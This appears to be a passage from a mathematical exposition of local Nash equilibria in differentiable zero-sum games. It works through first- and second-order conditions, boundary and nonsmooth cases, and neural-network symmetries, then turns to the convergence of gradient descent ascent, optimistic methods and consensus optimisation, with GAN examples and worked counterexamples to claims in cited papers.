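Some work on general-sum games assumes the stronger property instead. *Low-Rank* uses the costs x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, for which the origin is an equilibrium although v′ = [−2 −3; −3 −2] has eigenvalues 1 and −5. Gradient steps that start at (ε, −ε) move away from the origin. *Low-Rank* therefore restricts its convergence results to what it calls stable equilibria, where v′ is invertible and negative semi-definite. Its Lemma 2.4 shows that in a zero-sum game invertibility is the only extra assumption needed.

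This affects GANs because, in practice, the generator usually minimizes −log D instead of log(1 − D), which makes the game not zero-sum. At D = ½, both costs have slope −½ in the discriminator's score. Their second derivatives differ (+¼ for −log D and −¼ for log(1 − D)), but these enter v′ only multiplied by the slope of the score in the generator's weights, which is zero if the discriminator is flat. At the ideal solution, where the generator matches the data and D is ½ everywhere, the two versions therefore have the same v′, and it is negative semi-definite. At any other equilibrium of the practical version, the zero-sum result does not guarantee that v′ is negative semi-definite.

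### Players at the edge of their strategy sets

The proof moves each player in any direction, which is impossible at the boundary of a strategy set. Consider the payoff x − x² − y², which player x minimizes over [0, 1] and player y maximizes over all real numbers. When y = 0, the payoff is x(1 − x), which is never below 0 on [0, 1], and when x = 0, player y does best at y = 0. So (0, 0) is an equilibrium. But v = (−1, 0) there, which is not zero, and v′ = [2 0; 0 −2] is not negative semi-definite, because wᵀv′w = 2 for w = (1, 0). Player x could lower the payoff by going below 0, but cannot leave the interval. For moves to the right, the slope raises the payoff by x, which outweighs the x² by which the curvature lowers it.

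For convex strategy sets X and Y, the corrected first-order condition is

∇x f·(x − x*) ≥ 0 ≥ ∇y f·(y − y*)

for every x in X and every y in Y. Because X is convex, player x can move along the whole segment from x* to x, and the first small step along it must not lower the payoff. Zhang and colleagues derive this inequality for a wider class of points that includes local Nash equilibria, and show that it reduces to zero gradients in the interior. In terms of the field, v·(z − z*) is at most 0 for every allowed pair z = (x, y), so v has no component pointing into the set. In the example, the condition says that 1·x ≥ 0 for x in [0, 1], which is true.

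The second-order condition needs a similar restriction. *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks* (Jiang and Chen, 2022) requires uᵀf_xx u ≥ 0 only for directions u in which f has zero slope and a sufficiently short straight step stays inside X. The requirement for y is the same with the inequality reversed. In the example, player x can only move right, where the slope is 1, so no direction needs to be tested.

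In adversarial training, the attacker can often change each pixel by at most ε. At a local equilibrium, the slope of the loss is then zero for every pixel whose change is strictly within the limits, at least zero for a pixel at +ε, and at most zero for a pixel at −ε. If the slope is non-zero for a pixel at a limit, the curvature in that pixel does not matter. If it is non-zero for every pixel at a limit, and the classifier's weights have no limits of their own, deleting those pixels' rows and columns from v′ leaves a matrix that is negative semi-definite by the usual cancellation. The full matrix v′ may not be negative semi-definite.

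Jiang and Chen require straight steps that stay inside the set because its boundary may be curved. Let player x choose a point (x₁, x₂) in the disc of radius 1 centred at (1, 0), and let the payoff be x₁ − 0.4x₂² − y². At the origin the disc's edge runs in the direction (0, 1), along which the slope is zero and the curvature is −0.8. A small step in that direction would lower the payoff, but it would leave the disc. Every point of the disc has x₁ ≥ x₂²/2, so the payoff with y = 0 is at least 0.1x₂² and the origin is an equilibrium. Jiang and Chen show that the restriction to straight steps makes no difference if the strategy sets have only flat faces, like the attacker's box.

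The players' constraints can also be coupled, so that one player's allowed choices depend on the other's. Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2024) study this case with a convex set of allowed pairs in *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*. They show that a boundary point z* is a strict equilibrium if v·(z − z*) < 0 for every other allowed pair z nearby. With coupled constraints, an equilibrium need not satisfy this inequality, even with ≤ in place of <. For example, let the payoff be x + 2y and allow only pairs with x ≥ y. At the origin, player x can only increase x and player y can only decrease y, so either would lose by moving alone. But v is (−1, 2), and the allowed pair (1, 1) gives v·z = 1.

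If the inequality can hold with equality, the point may not be a local Nash equilibrium at all, although Gupta and colleagues say that only strictness is lost. For the payoff −x² − y² with x in [0, 1], v is zero at the origin and equality holds for every z, but player x gains by moving to 0.1.

### Kinks and missing second derivatives

At the equilibrium of |x| − |y|, neither player's slope exists, so v and v′ are undefined there. ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, can compute this payoff exactly, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

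Where the payoff is not differentiable, one-sided slopes replace the gradient. The one-sided slope along u is the rate at which the payoff changes as a player starts to move along u. At a local equilibrium, player x's one-sided slopes are all at least 0 and player y's are all at most 0. For example, |x| has slope 1 in both directions at x = 0. If the payoff is differentiable, the slopes along u and −u are opposite numbers, so both must be zero, which is the usual condition that the gradient is zero. Along directions where the one-sided slope is zero, the one-sided second derivative must be at least 0 for player x and at most 0 for player y.

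Jiang and Chen check that these slopes exist for a two-layer ReLU network followed by a smooth function. A unit with a positive input passes on any small change, a unit with a negative input passes on none, and a unit whose input is exactly 0 passes on only increases. However, their formula for the second derivative includes the curvature of the smooth function but omits the curvature of the network, which comes from multiplying one layer's weights by the other's. For example, suppose a player minimises the output w₂·max(0, w₁) of a network with two weights. Moving from the origin to (t, −t) for t > 0 lowers the output by t², so the second derivative in that direction is −2. Their formula gives 0, so the origin would pass the test even though the player can gain by moving.

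The problem can go unnoticed in software. PyTorch, for instance, sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 when its input is 0. If |x| and |y| are built from ReLU units, the computed v and v′ are both zero at the origin for |x| − |y| and for |y| − |x|. The computed matrix therefore passes the test in both games, although in the second each player is at the worst point available.

A payoff may also have a gradient but no second derivative. The gradient of |x|^(3/2) − |y|^(3/2) is zero at the origin, as it must be, but the curvature grows without limit as x or y approaches 0, so v′ does not exist there.

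Even if every second derivative exists, the cross terms cancel only if f_yx is the transpose of f_xy, which can fail when the second derivatives are not continuous. The standard example is

f = xy(x² − y²)/(x² + y²), with f = 0 at the origin.

The payoff is zero along both axes, so neither player can change it alone from the origin, which is therefore an equilibrium. The slope in x is −y along the y-axis, and the slope in y is x along the x-axis, so the two cross-derivatives at the origin are −1 and 1. The derivative of v there is the matrix J = [0 1; 1 0], which is not negative semi-definite because wᵀJw = 2 for w = (1, 1). Ratliff and colleagues rule out this case by assuming continuous second derivatives, which make the cross-derivatives equal.

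## The sufficient condition and the points it leaves undecided

At a local Nash equilibrium, v is zero and v′ is negative semi-definite. If v is zero at a point and v′ is negative definite there, which is a slightly stronger condition, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium.

The proof again takes the players one at a time. If v′ is negative definite at (x*, y*), then f_xx is positive definite there, with smallest eigenvalue μ > 0. Because the second derivatives are continuous, the eigenvalues of f_xx stay above μ/2 when y is held at y* and x is within some distance δ of x*. If player x moves a distance t < δ in any direction, the payoff starts with slope zero and its curvature stays above μ/2, so it rises by at least μt²/4. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that player y loses by any short move.

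The same δ works in every direction because μ is the smallest curvature over all directions. The theorem does not apply to the earlier payoff (x₂ − x₁²)(x₂ − 3x₁²) − y², because its f_xx at the origin is [0 0; 0 2], so μ is 0. That payoff rises along every line in x through the origin but falls along a parabola.

Ratliff and colleagues call a stationary point a differential Nash equilibrium if each player's cost has a positive definite second derivative in that player's own strategy. In a zero-sum game this is equivalent to v′ being negative definite, but in other games it is weaker. When Betty's cost has the coefficient 3, for example, the origin is a differential Nash equilibrium although v′ = [−1 3; 1 −1] is not even negative semi-definite. In every game, a stationary point where v′ is negative definite is a differential Nash equilibrium, because for a vector w that is zero outside one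 player's coordinates, wᵀv′w depends only on that player's own second derivative. Mescheder and colleagues warn that their corollary fails in general two-player games, but only its necessary condition does.

If a strategy has infinitely many coordinates, positive curvature in every direction does not guarantee a local minimum, because the curvatures may have no positive lower bound. Suppose player x chooses a sequence x₁, x₂, … to minimise the sum of xₙ²/n − xₙ⁴. The payoff curves upward in every direction at the origin. But changing only the n-th coordinate from 0 to t gives a payoff of t²/n − t⁴, which is negative once t exceeds 1/√n. Since 1/√n can be arbitrarily small, the origin is not a local minimum. Ratliff and colleagues allow strategies that are functions of time, so their definition of "positive definite" requires a common positive lower bound on the curvatures.

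### How far the inequality holds

Continuity guarantees some δ but gives no number. A bound on the third derivatives does. Suppose that the third derivative of f along any straight line in x never exceeds ρ in size. The error of the second-order Taylor approximation at distance t is then at most ρt³/6, a lemma of Nesterov and Polyak that *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Cubic Regularization for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) restates. Since the slope is zero and the curvature is at least μ,

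f(x* + tu, y*) − f(x*, y*) ≥ ½μt² − ρt³/6 = t²(3μ − ρt)/6

for every unit vector u. The right-hand side is positive for every t between 0 and 3μ/ρ, so player x loses by any move shorter than 3μ/ρ.

For f = x³ − 3x − y² at (1, 0), the second derivative in x is 6 and the third derivative is 6 everywhere, so the radius is 3·6/6 = 3, which matches the true distance found earlier. The bound is exact because the third derivative is constant, so the Taylor error equals its upper bound at every distance. Player y has curvature 2 and no third derivative, so its inequality holds at any distance. It helps to compute μ and ρ separately for each player. Pooling them here would pair y's μ = 2 with x's ρ = 6 and give a radius of only 1.

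The true distance is usually longer than the bound. For example, the rippled parabola x² + ε^(3/2) sin(x/ε) with ε = 0.0001 has a curvature of about 102 at its second-lowest minimum, and its third derivative reaches a million. The bound is 0.0003, but the payoff doesn't drop below its value at that minimum until about 0.00055 away.

### When v′ is only semi-definite

The necessary condition allows zero curvature and the sufficient condition does not. Stationary points in between can go either way.

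For f = x³ − y², v′ at the origin is [0 0; 0 −2], which is negative semi-definite, but the origin is not an equilibrium because player x gains by moving to any negative x, however small. For f = x⁴ − y⁴, v′ at the origin is the zero matrix, and the origin is a strict global equilibrium because each player loses by any move. For f = −x⁴ + y⁴, v′ at the origin is also the zero matrix, but each player is at the worst point available to them.

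When each player controls one number, higher derivatives usually determine whether the point is a local Nash equilibrium. The first nonzero derivative in each player's variable must be of even order, positive for x and negative for y. With several coordinates, checking this along every line is not enough, as the parabola example shows.

A stationary point where v′ is negative semi-definite and invertible need not be a local Nash equilibrium. For an ordinary function, the same two conditions on the Hessian would guarantee a local maximum, because the Hessian is symmetric. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample that amounts to the payoff f = x³ + xy. At the origin v′ is [0 −1; 1 0], which meets both conditions, but with y = 0 the payoff is x³ and player x gains by moving left, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium.

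A stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium if v′ is negative semi-definite throughout a convex neighbourhood of the point, not only at the point itself. With y held fixed, on the segment from x* to any other x in the neighbourhood, the payoff starts with slope zero and never curves downward, so it never falls below its starting value. The same argument applies to y with the signs reversed. The equilibrium is perhaps not strict. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) prove this for any number of players in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, and call such points stable fixed points. Letcher and colleagues, who include several of the same people, later redefined the term so that the condition applies only at the point itself. They use x³ + xy to show that a stable fixed point in the new sense need not be an equilibrium.

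The converse in the 2018 paper, that every local Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is a stable fixed point in the older sense, is false. Its proof checks v′ only at the equilibrium, but v′ can fail to be semi-definite arbitrarily close to it, as happens for the earlier payoff −x²y² − y² and for the linear GAN of Nagarajan and Kolter. The paper's conclusion that the two notions coincide for GANs is therefore also false.

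The neighbourhood condition is stronger than the proof requires. The proof changes one player's strategy at a time, so it is enough that f_xx is positive semi-definite at nearby points (x, y*) and f_yy is negative semi-definite at nearby points (x*, y). At the origin, the payoff −x²y² − y² satisfies this weaker condition but not the neighbourhood condition. The weaker condition is still not necessary. The payoff x⁶(2 + sin(1/x)) − y², with the first term set to 0 at x = 0, has a strict equilibrium at the origin, although its second derivative in x changes sign infinitely often as x approaches 0.

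Some papers merge the two conditions into an "if and only if". *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey by Padala and Gujar (2018), wrongly attributes to Mescheder and colleagues the claim that a point is stationary with v′ negative semi-definite if and only if it is a local Nash equilibrium. The claim is false, because the payoff x³ − y² has a stationary point at the origin where v′ is negative semi-definite, but the origin is not an equilibrium. *Smooth markets*, by Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), studies games in which every interaction between two players is zero-sum. It states that a fixed point is a local Nash equilibrium if and only if it is stable, which in that paper means that v′ is negative definite. The payoff x⁴ − y⁴ is a counterexample to the "only if", even though the paper counts only strict equilibria.

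### Isolation

If v′ is invertible at a stationary point, then v is one-to-one nearby, by the inverse function theorem, and so has no other zero there. Ratliff and colleagues use this to show that a differential Nash equilibrium with invertible v′ is isolated. Their theorem needs invertibility because equilibria can otherwise fill a line, as they do in the original game between Betty and Sue, where v′ = [−1 1; 1 −1] sends (1, 1) to zero.

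In a zero-sum game, the assumption that v′ is invertible holds at every differential Nash equilibrium. If v′w = 0, then wᵀv′w = 0, and because v′ is negative definite, w = 0. Every such equilibrium is therefore isolated. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* points out that an equilibrium with invertible v′ is isolated even if v′ is only semi-definite, as in the game xy.

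The third derivatives also determine how much room the equilibrium has. Write z for the pair (x, y) and r for its distance from z*, let μ be the smallest curvature of either player, and let ρ now bound the third derivatives along all lines in z. Because v differs from ∇f only in the signs of some entries, v(z) differs from v′(z − z*) by at most ρr²/2. Hence

v(z)·(z − z*) ≤ −μr² + ρr³/2,

which is negative for r between 0 and 2μ/ρ, so v has no other zero within that distance. In x³ − 3x − y² the two players' strategies do not interact, so we can apply the bound to x alone, with μ = ρ = 6. It gives 2, and the nearest other stationary point, (−1, 0), is exactly 2 away from (1, 0).

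### Small changes to the payoff

Differential Nash equilibria also persist under small changes to the game. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* proves that if f has such an equilibrium and g is any smooth function, then f + tg has exactly one differential Nash equilibrium close to the old one for every small enough t. This is again because v′ is invertible, so v = 0 can be solved for the new position.

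The payoff f = x² + 3xy − 2y² has its equilibrium at the origin. Adding tx to f changes the field to (−2x − 3y − t, 3x − 4y), which is zero at (−4t/17, −3t/17). The equilibrium therefore moves in proportion to t, and v′ stays the same.

Degenerate equilibria are much more sensitive to small changes in the payoff. Adding tx to x⁴ − y⁴ moves the equilibrium to x = −(t/4)^(1/3), so t = 10⁻⁶ moves it by about 0.006. Subtracting tx² from the same payoff, with t > 0, makes the origin a local maximum for player x, who is minimizing, so the equilibrium there is lost and two new ones appear at x = ±√(t/2). Ratliff and colleagues show that Betty and Sue's whole line of equilibria disappears if Betty's cost gains a term εu₁, for any nonzero ε, however small. Betty's best reply becomes u₂ − ε while Sue's is still u₁, and no pair of choices satisfies both.

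In practice, training estimates payoffs from samples, so a theorem about equilibria that survive small changes to the payoff is useful. The theorem gives no bound on how small the change must be, and when μ is tiny the allowed change may be tiny too.

### What "almost all" means

A count of equations suggests that degenerate equilibria are exceptional. If the players have m coordinates between them, v = 0 is a system of m equations in m unknowns, which typically has isolated solutions. A zero eigenvalue of f_xx adds the equation det f_xx = 0, and m + 1 equations in m unknowns typically have no solution. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* makes this argument rigorous, using a theorem from differential topology to prove that the payoffs whose local Nash equilibria are all differential include an open and dense set of smooth functions. "Dense" means that an arbitrarily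 small change brings any payoff into the set, and "open" means that a payoff in the set stays there under all sufficiently small changes.

The paper also describes the exceptions as a set of measure zero, which does not follow, because an open dense set can have a complement of positive measure. For example, if the rational numbers are listed and an open interval of length 0.01/2ⁿ is placed around the n-th one, the union of the intervals is open and dense in the real line but has total length at most 0.01. The description can still be defended in another way, because if one adds linear and quadratic terms with random coefficients to any fixed smooth payoff, then with probability one every local Nash equilibrium of the result is differential.

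### Neural networks are among the exceptions

The theorem concerns all smooth functions of the players' weights. Neural network payoffs are special because many different weight settings compute the same function.

One of the paper's own examples has this property. Two players play rock-paper-scissors, and each chooses its probabilities by applying a softmax function to three weights (exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1). Shifting all three of a player's weights by the same amount doesn't change its probabilities, so the equilibria form a continuum in which each player's weights are all equal. In the paper's experiment, adding 0.001(‖w₂‖² − ‖w₁‖²) to the payoff, a term that rewards both players for large weights, made player 1 drift away from the equilibrium and end up always playing the same action. The added term can remove the flat direction because it depends on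 the weights directly, but changing the rules of rock-paper-scissors never would, because the flat direction comes from the softmax.

*From Global to Local* (2025) lists the corresponding symmetries in larger networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's output unchanged. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, makes the output independent of the scale of the weights that feed into it. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, but the swap is a discrete change, so it creates copies of an equilibrium elsewhere rather than a flat direction.

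Suppose the generator of a GAN has ReLU units. Let x(s) be the curve of weights obtained by rescaling one of them, starting from an equilibrium at s = 0. The samples are the same at every s, so every point on the curve is stationary for player x, and ∇x f(x(s), y*) = 0 for all s. Differentiating at s = 0 gives

f_xx x′(0) = 0.

The matrix f_xx therefore has a zero eigenvalue, so the equilibrium is not a differential Nash equilibrium. Since ∇y f is also constant along the curve, v′ sends the vector (x′(0), 0) to zero, so v′ is not invertible either. The only exception is a unit whose weights are all zero, because rescaling doesn't change them. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves the general version for a single loss function, which is that each independent continuous symmetry contributes a zero eigenvalue to the Hessian at a stationary point.

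In adversarial training the classifier is player x, and its Hessian is singular even away from stationary points. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) considers networks with two outputs, a fully connected last layer and the usual cross-entropy loss. If the last hidden layer has h units, the Hessian has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues wherever it exists, for any data and any architecture before that layer. The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so adding the same number to both weights leaving a hidden unit, or to both biases, does not change it. The same shift leaves the loss unchanged for any number of classes, so a standard classifier in adversarial training never reaches a differential Nash equilibrium.

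Extra parameters add flat directions that depend on the data. If a linear model with 1,000 weights can fit 100 examples exactly, the exact fits form a set of at least 900 dimensions, and the squared loss is zero throughout that set.

So "almost all" does not cover these games. By the theorem, an arbitrarily small change can make them non-degenerate, but only if it breaks the symmetry, and changing the training data does not break it.

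Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, often breaks the symmetry that produces a continuum of equilibria. For example, if the payoff is (w₁w₂ − 1)² − y² and player x controls both weights, every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 with y = 0 is an equilibrium. Adding λ(w₁² + w₂²) for a small λ leaves only two equilibria, near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the eigenvalues of f_xx are 4 − 4λ and 4λ. Both are differential equilibria, but at λ = 0.0001 the radius bound 3μ/ρ is only about 0.00014, even though both are global equilibria. With batch normalisation, weight decay can remove the equilibrium altogether. If the output does not depend on the scale of a set of weights, shrinking them lowers the penalty without changing the rest of the payoff, so no non-zero setting of them is stationary.

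Units with a smooth activation such as tanh do not allow rescaling, so not every network has exact flat directions. But *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that broken symmetries still leave directions of small curvature. In a deep network without activations, inserting any invertible matrix followed by its inverse between two layers leaves the output unchanged, which gives far more flat directions than rescaling single units. ReLU units break most of these symmetries, but only weakly, so the curvature along the formerly flat directions is small rather than zero. At such a point v′ may be negative definite, which satisfies the sufficient condition, but with a μ so small that the guaranteed neighbourhood is negligible.

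Convergence proofs for GANs have had to allow for equilibria that are not isolated. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem permits many equilibria in one neighbourhood, provided its assumptions hold at each. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) assumes that equivalent equilibria form a surface, and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) keeps that assumption.

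The sufficient condition can be repaired in a similar way. Suppose that at a stationary point f_xx is positive definite except along the directions produced by a continuous symmetry of player x's network. Choose a slice through x* that crosses those directions, so that x* is a strict local minimum within the slice. The symmetry carries any nearby x to a point on the slice with the same payoff, which is at least the payoff at x*. Player x therefore cannot gain by a small move, and if the same holds for y, the point is a local Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one. For a single network, *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats the curvature that remains after removing the symmetries as the meaningful one.

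In practice this means comparing the number of zero eigenvalues in each player's block with the number of independent symmetry directions. If the numbers match and the other eigenvalues have the right sign, the point is an equilibrium. Any additional zero could be the harmless result of surplus parameters, or the payoff could behave like x³ in that direction, in which case the point is not an equilibrium. It is also difficult to tell zero eigenvalues from nearly zero ones when weakly broken symmetries produce many tiny eigenvalues.

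## Which points gradient training settles at

Gradient training may not end at a local Nash equilibrium. The second-order conditions for an equilibrium depend on the sign of wᵀv′w, while the behavior of training near a stationary point depends on the real parts of the eigenvalues of v′.

The plain training rule is gradient descent ascent, in which x steps down its gradient and y steps up its gradient at the same time. If z is the pair (x, y) and h is the learning rate, one step replaces z with z + hv(z). Near a stationary point z*, v(z) is approximately v′(z − z*), so a step multiplies the displacement z − z* by I + hv′. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this multiplies the displacement by 1 + hλ, and

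|1 + hλ|² = 1 + 2h Re λ + h²|λ|².

For small h, the displacement shrinks if Re λ is negative and grows if it is positive. A stable point is a stationary point at which every eigenvalue of v′ has negative real part. If training starts close enough to a stable point and takes small enough steps, it converges to that point.

### Stable points that are not equilibria

Negative definiteness implies stability. Suppose v′w = λw, where w = a + ib may be complex. Multiplying from the left by the conjugate transpose of w and taking real parts gives

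Re λ (|a|² + |b|²) = aᵀv′a + bᵀv′b.

If v′ is negative definite, every eigenvalue λ of v′ has a negative real part. In a zero-sum game, every differential Nash equilibrium is therefore a stable point, as Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry note. If v′ is only negative semi-definite, then Re λ ≤ 0. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, conclude that a local Nash equilibrium, which they call a "local min-max" point, is stable if no eigenvalue of v′ has real part zero.

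The converse is false. The earlier matrix [−2 −6; 0 −2] showed this for matrices in general, but it can't come from a zero-sum game, where the two off-diagonal blocks of v′ are always minus each other's transposes. For a zero-sum counterexample, take

f = x² + 2xy + y²/2, with v′ = [−2 −2; 2 1].

The eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 1.32i, so the origin is stable. With steps of 0.1, the distance to the origin shrinks by about 4% per step on average, and about 1.5% of it remains after 100 steps. Yet at x = 0 the payoff is y²/2, so the maximising player would gain by moving away from y = 0 in either direction.

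Training converges to the origin because the change in x pulls y back. If y moves slightly above 0 while x is at 0, the slope in y, 2x + y, is positive, so gradient ascent pushes y further up. But the slope in x, 2x + 2y, is also positive, so gradient descent moves x down. Once x falls below −y/2, the slope in y is negative and y moves back toward 0.

When each player controls one number, let p and r be the second derivatives in x and y, and q the cross-derivative. The origin is stable exactly when r < p and q² > pr. It is a strict equilibrium if p > 0 > r, which satisfies both inequalities. A stable point that is not an equilibrium can have p and r of the same sign, provided the player with the wrong curvature has the weaker curvature and the interaction is strong enough that q² > pr. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) derives a family of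 such games that includes the example above.

Training need not spiral into such a point. Daskalakis and Panageas use f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, where x = 0 is the minimising player's worst choice when y = 0. The eigenvalues of v′ are −0.2 and −0.55, so the players approach the origin without oscillating.

Local minima and maxima of f can't be stable, although Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry warn that they could be. Let H be the Hessian of f and D the diagonal matrix with −1 for each coordinate of x and 1 for each coordinate of y, so that v′ = DH. At a local minimum with invertible H, H is positive definite and has a symmetric square root R. Then Rv′R⁻¹ = RDR, a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues as v′. By Sylvester's law of inertia, it has as many positive eigenvalues as D, one for each coordinate of y, so training leaves the point. At a local maximum with invertible H, the same argument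 applied to −H gives one positive eigenvalue for each coordinate of x. If H is singular, so is v′, and the point isn't stable. Every stable point of a zero-sum game is therefore a saddle of f in the optimiser's sense, though possibly one with the wrong orientation for the players.

Stability at least describes where training can end. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and the step size is below 1/L, the starting points from which training converges to an unstable stationary point have total volume zero. Training from a random start therefore has probability zero of settling at the origin of −x² + y², where v′ = [2 0; 0 2] and both players are at their worst. Training can settle at the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) lists such limits and the computational hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium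 among the difficulties of games without convexity.

### Training that circles an equilibrium

For f = xy, the origin is an equilibrium and v′ = [0 −1; 1 0] is negative semi-definite, with eigenvalues ±i. One step takes (x, y) to (x − hy, y + hx), and

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

Each gradient step of size h multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + h²). After 100 steps of size 0.1, the distance has grown by a factor of about 1.64. A smaller h slows the growth but does not stop it. The same happens at any stationary point where v′ has a nonzero, purely imaginary eigenvalue λ, because |1 + hλ| then exceeds 1 for every h > 0.

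*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* turns this game into a GAN with two weights, the Dirac-GAN. The real data is always the number 0. The generator has one weight x and always outputs x. The discriminator has one weight y and gives a sample s the score ys, where a high score marks the sample as generated. Apart from a constant, the payoff is

f(x, y) = −log(1 + e^(−xy)),

and its field is (−y, x) divided by 1 + e^(xy). This is the field of xy multiplied by a positive number. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat, and the eigenvalues there are ±i/2. With infinitely small steps, the weights circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. With any positive step, the distance grows. The generator reaches 0 just when the discriminator's slope is steepest, so the discriminator pushes it straight past. If the players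 take turns instead of moving together, the weights stay in a ring around the equilibrium, provided the steps aren't too large.

Gradient training can converge rather than circle when v′ is only semi-definite. For f = xy − y², v′ = [0 −1; 1 −2], and both eigenvalues are −1. The payoff has no curvature in x, but the interaction term xy passes on the damping from y. Nagarajan and Kolter's convergence theorem for GANs relies on this mechanism, since at its ideal solution the generator has no curvature and the discriminator does. The theorem does not cover the Dirac-GAN, whose data sits on a single point. The discriminator's score at that point is 0 whatever its slope, so nothing pulls the slope back to zero.

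Adding curvature for the discriminator repairs the Dirac-GAN. If the payoff includes a penalty −γy²/2 on the discriminator's slope, the eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼),

which have negative real part for every γ > 0 and both equal −½ at γ = 1. Random noise added to the samples has a similar effect. The paper proves that a penalty on the discriminator's squared slope, on either real or generated samples, also gives local convergence in general GANs whose generator can match the data, under regularity assumptions. Two popular alternatives, the Wasserstein GAN and its version with a different gradient penalty, fail on the Dirac-GAN when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step.

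Where the real parts of the eigenvalues are zero, higher-order terms can determine whether training converges in the limit of small steps. The usual practical version of the GAN game has the same v′ at the origin, but its continuous-time system converges, though extremely slowly. Near the origin, the pull towards it shrinks faster than the outward drift caused by finite steps. With step size h, the two balance at a distance of about √(2h), so at h = 0.1 the weights keep circling roughly 0.45 from the equilibrium.

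Optimistic gradient descent ascent is meant to cancel the rotation by extrapolating. It replaces v(z_t) in the update with 2v(z_t) − v(z_(t−1)), where z_t is the pair after t steps. On f = xy, 100 steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance to the origin to about 0.61 of its starting value. The method can also converge to more points that aren't equilibria than plain training does. For f = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy, the maximising player is at its worst point at the origin, and the eigenvalues there are ±3.87i. Plain training spirals away from the origin, but the optimistic method spirals in when the step size is below about 0.13. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, for small steps, every stable point of plain training is also stable for the optimistic method.

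They also built a two-variable payoff with one local Nash equilibrium and two non-equilibrium points, one that attracts both methods and one that attracts only the optimistic method. From 10,000 random starts, plain training reached the equilibrium 78% of the time and the non-equilibrium point 19% of the time. The optimistic method reached the equilibrium 35% of the time and one of the two non-equilibrium points 55% of the time. The optimistic method did better in a ten-variable game with a planted equilibrium, which it reached from 87% of starts, compared with 79% for plain training.

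### How small the steps must be

Even at a stable point, training converges only if |1 + hλ| < 1 for every eigenvalue. Solving for h gives the bound of Mescheder and colleagues:

h < 2|Re λ| / |λ|².

A large imaginary part makes the step-size limit very small. For f = x² + 3xy − y², the eigenvalues are −2 ± 3i and the limit is about 0.31. At the best step size, the distance to the equilibrium halves about every four steps. For f = x² + 300xy − y², the eigenvalues are −2 ± 300i and the limit is about 0.00004. Even at the best step size, halving the distance takes about 31,000 steps.

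This problem doesn't arise when a single network minimizes its own loss by gradient descent, because the eigenvalues of a Hessian are real, and the bound for a real eigenvalue λ is 2/|λ|.

### Consensus optimisation

Mescheder and colleagues designed consensus optimisation to deal with both zero real parts and large imaginary parts. It starts from the function L = ½|v|², which is zero exactly at the stationary points and has gradient v′ᵀv. Minimising L alone can lead to unstable stationary points, or to local minima of L where v is not zero, and they found that it worked badly. They therefore add a multiple of this descent direction to the original field:

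v − γv′ᵀv, with γ > 0.

At a stationary point, the derivative of the new field is v′ − γv′ᵀv′, so for any vector w the quadratic form changes from wᵀv′w to

wᵀv′w − γ|v′w|².

Adding −γ∇(½‖v‖²), with γ > 0, to the players' joint update direction v changes its derivative at an equilibrium from v′ to v′ − γv′ᵀv′. For any vector w, the quadratic form of the new derivative is wᵀv′w − γ‖v′w‖². At a local Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the first term is at most zero. If v′ is invertible, the second is negative for every w ≠ 0. The new derivative is then negative definite, so training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges for small steps. For f = xy, the eigenvalues move from ±i to −γ ± i. In the game x² + 300xy − y², setting γ = 0.01 moves them from −2 ± 300i to about −902 ± 300i. This raises the largest stable step size by a factor of about 45, and at the best step size each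 step cuts the distance to the equilibrium to less than a third of its previous value.

Corollary 8, the convergence result, claims convergence to any local Nash equilibrium but omits the assumption that v′ is invertible. A constant payoff is a counterexample. Every point is an equilibrium and v is zero everywhere, so training stays where it starts and never reaches any other equilibrium nearby. The missing assumption matters for neural networks because the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units makes v′ singular at almost every equilibrium.

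Consensus optimisation also makes non-equilibria more attracting, since the added term pulls towards every stationary point. The origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2 stays stable for every γ > 0. At the origin of −x² + y², the new derivative is 2 − 4γ times the identity matrix. Plain training moves away from this point, but consensus optimisation with small steps converges to it once γ exceeds ½. More generally, a large enough γ makes any stationary point with invertible v′ attracting. Mescheder and colleagues used γ = 10 in one of their GAN experiments.

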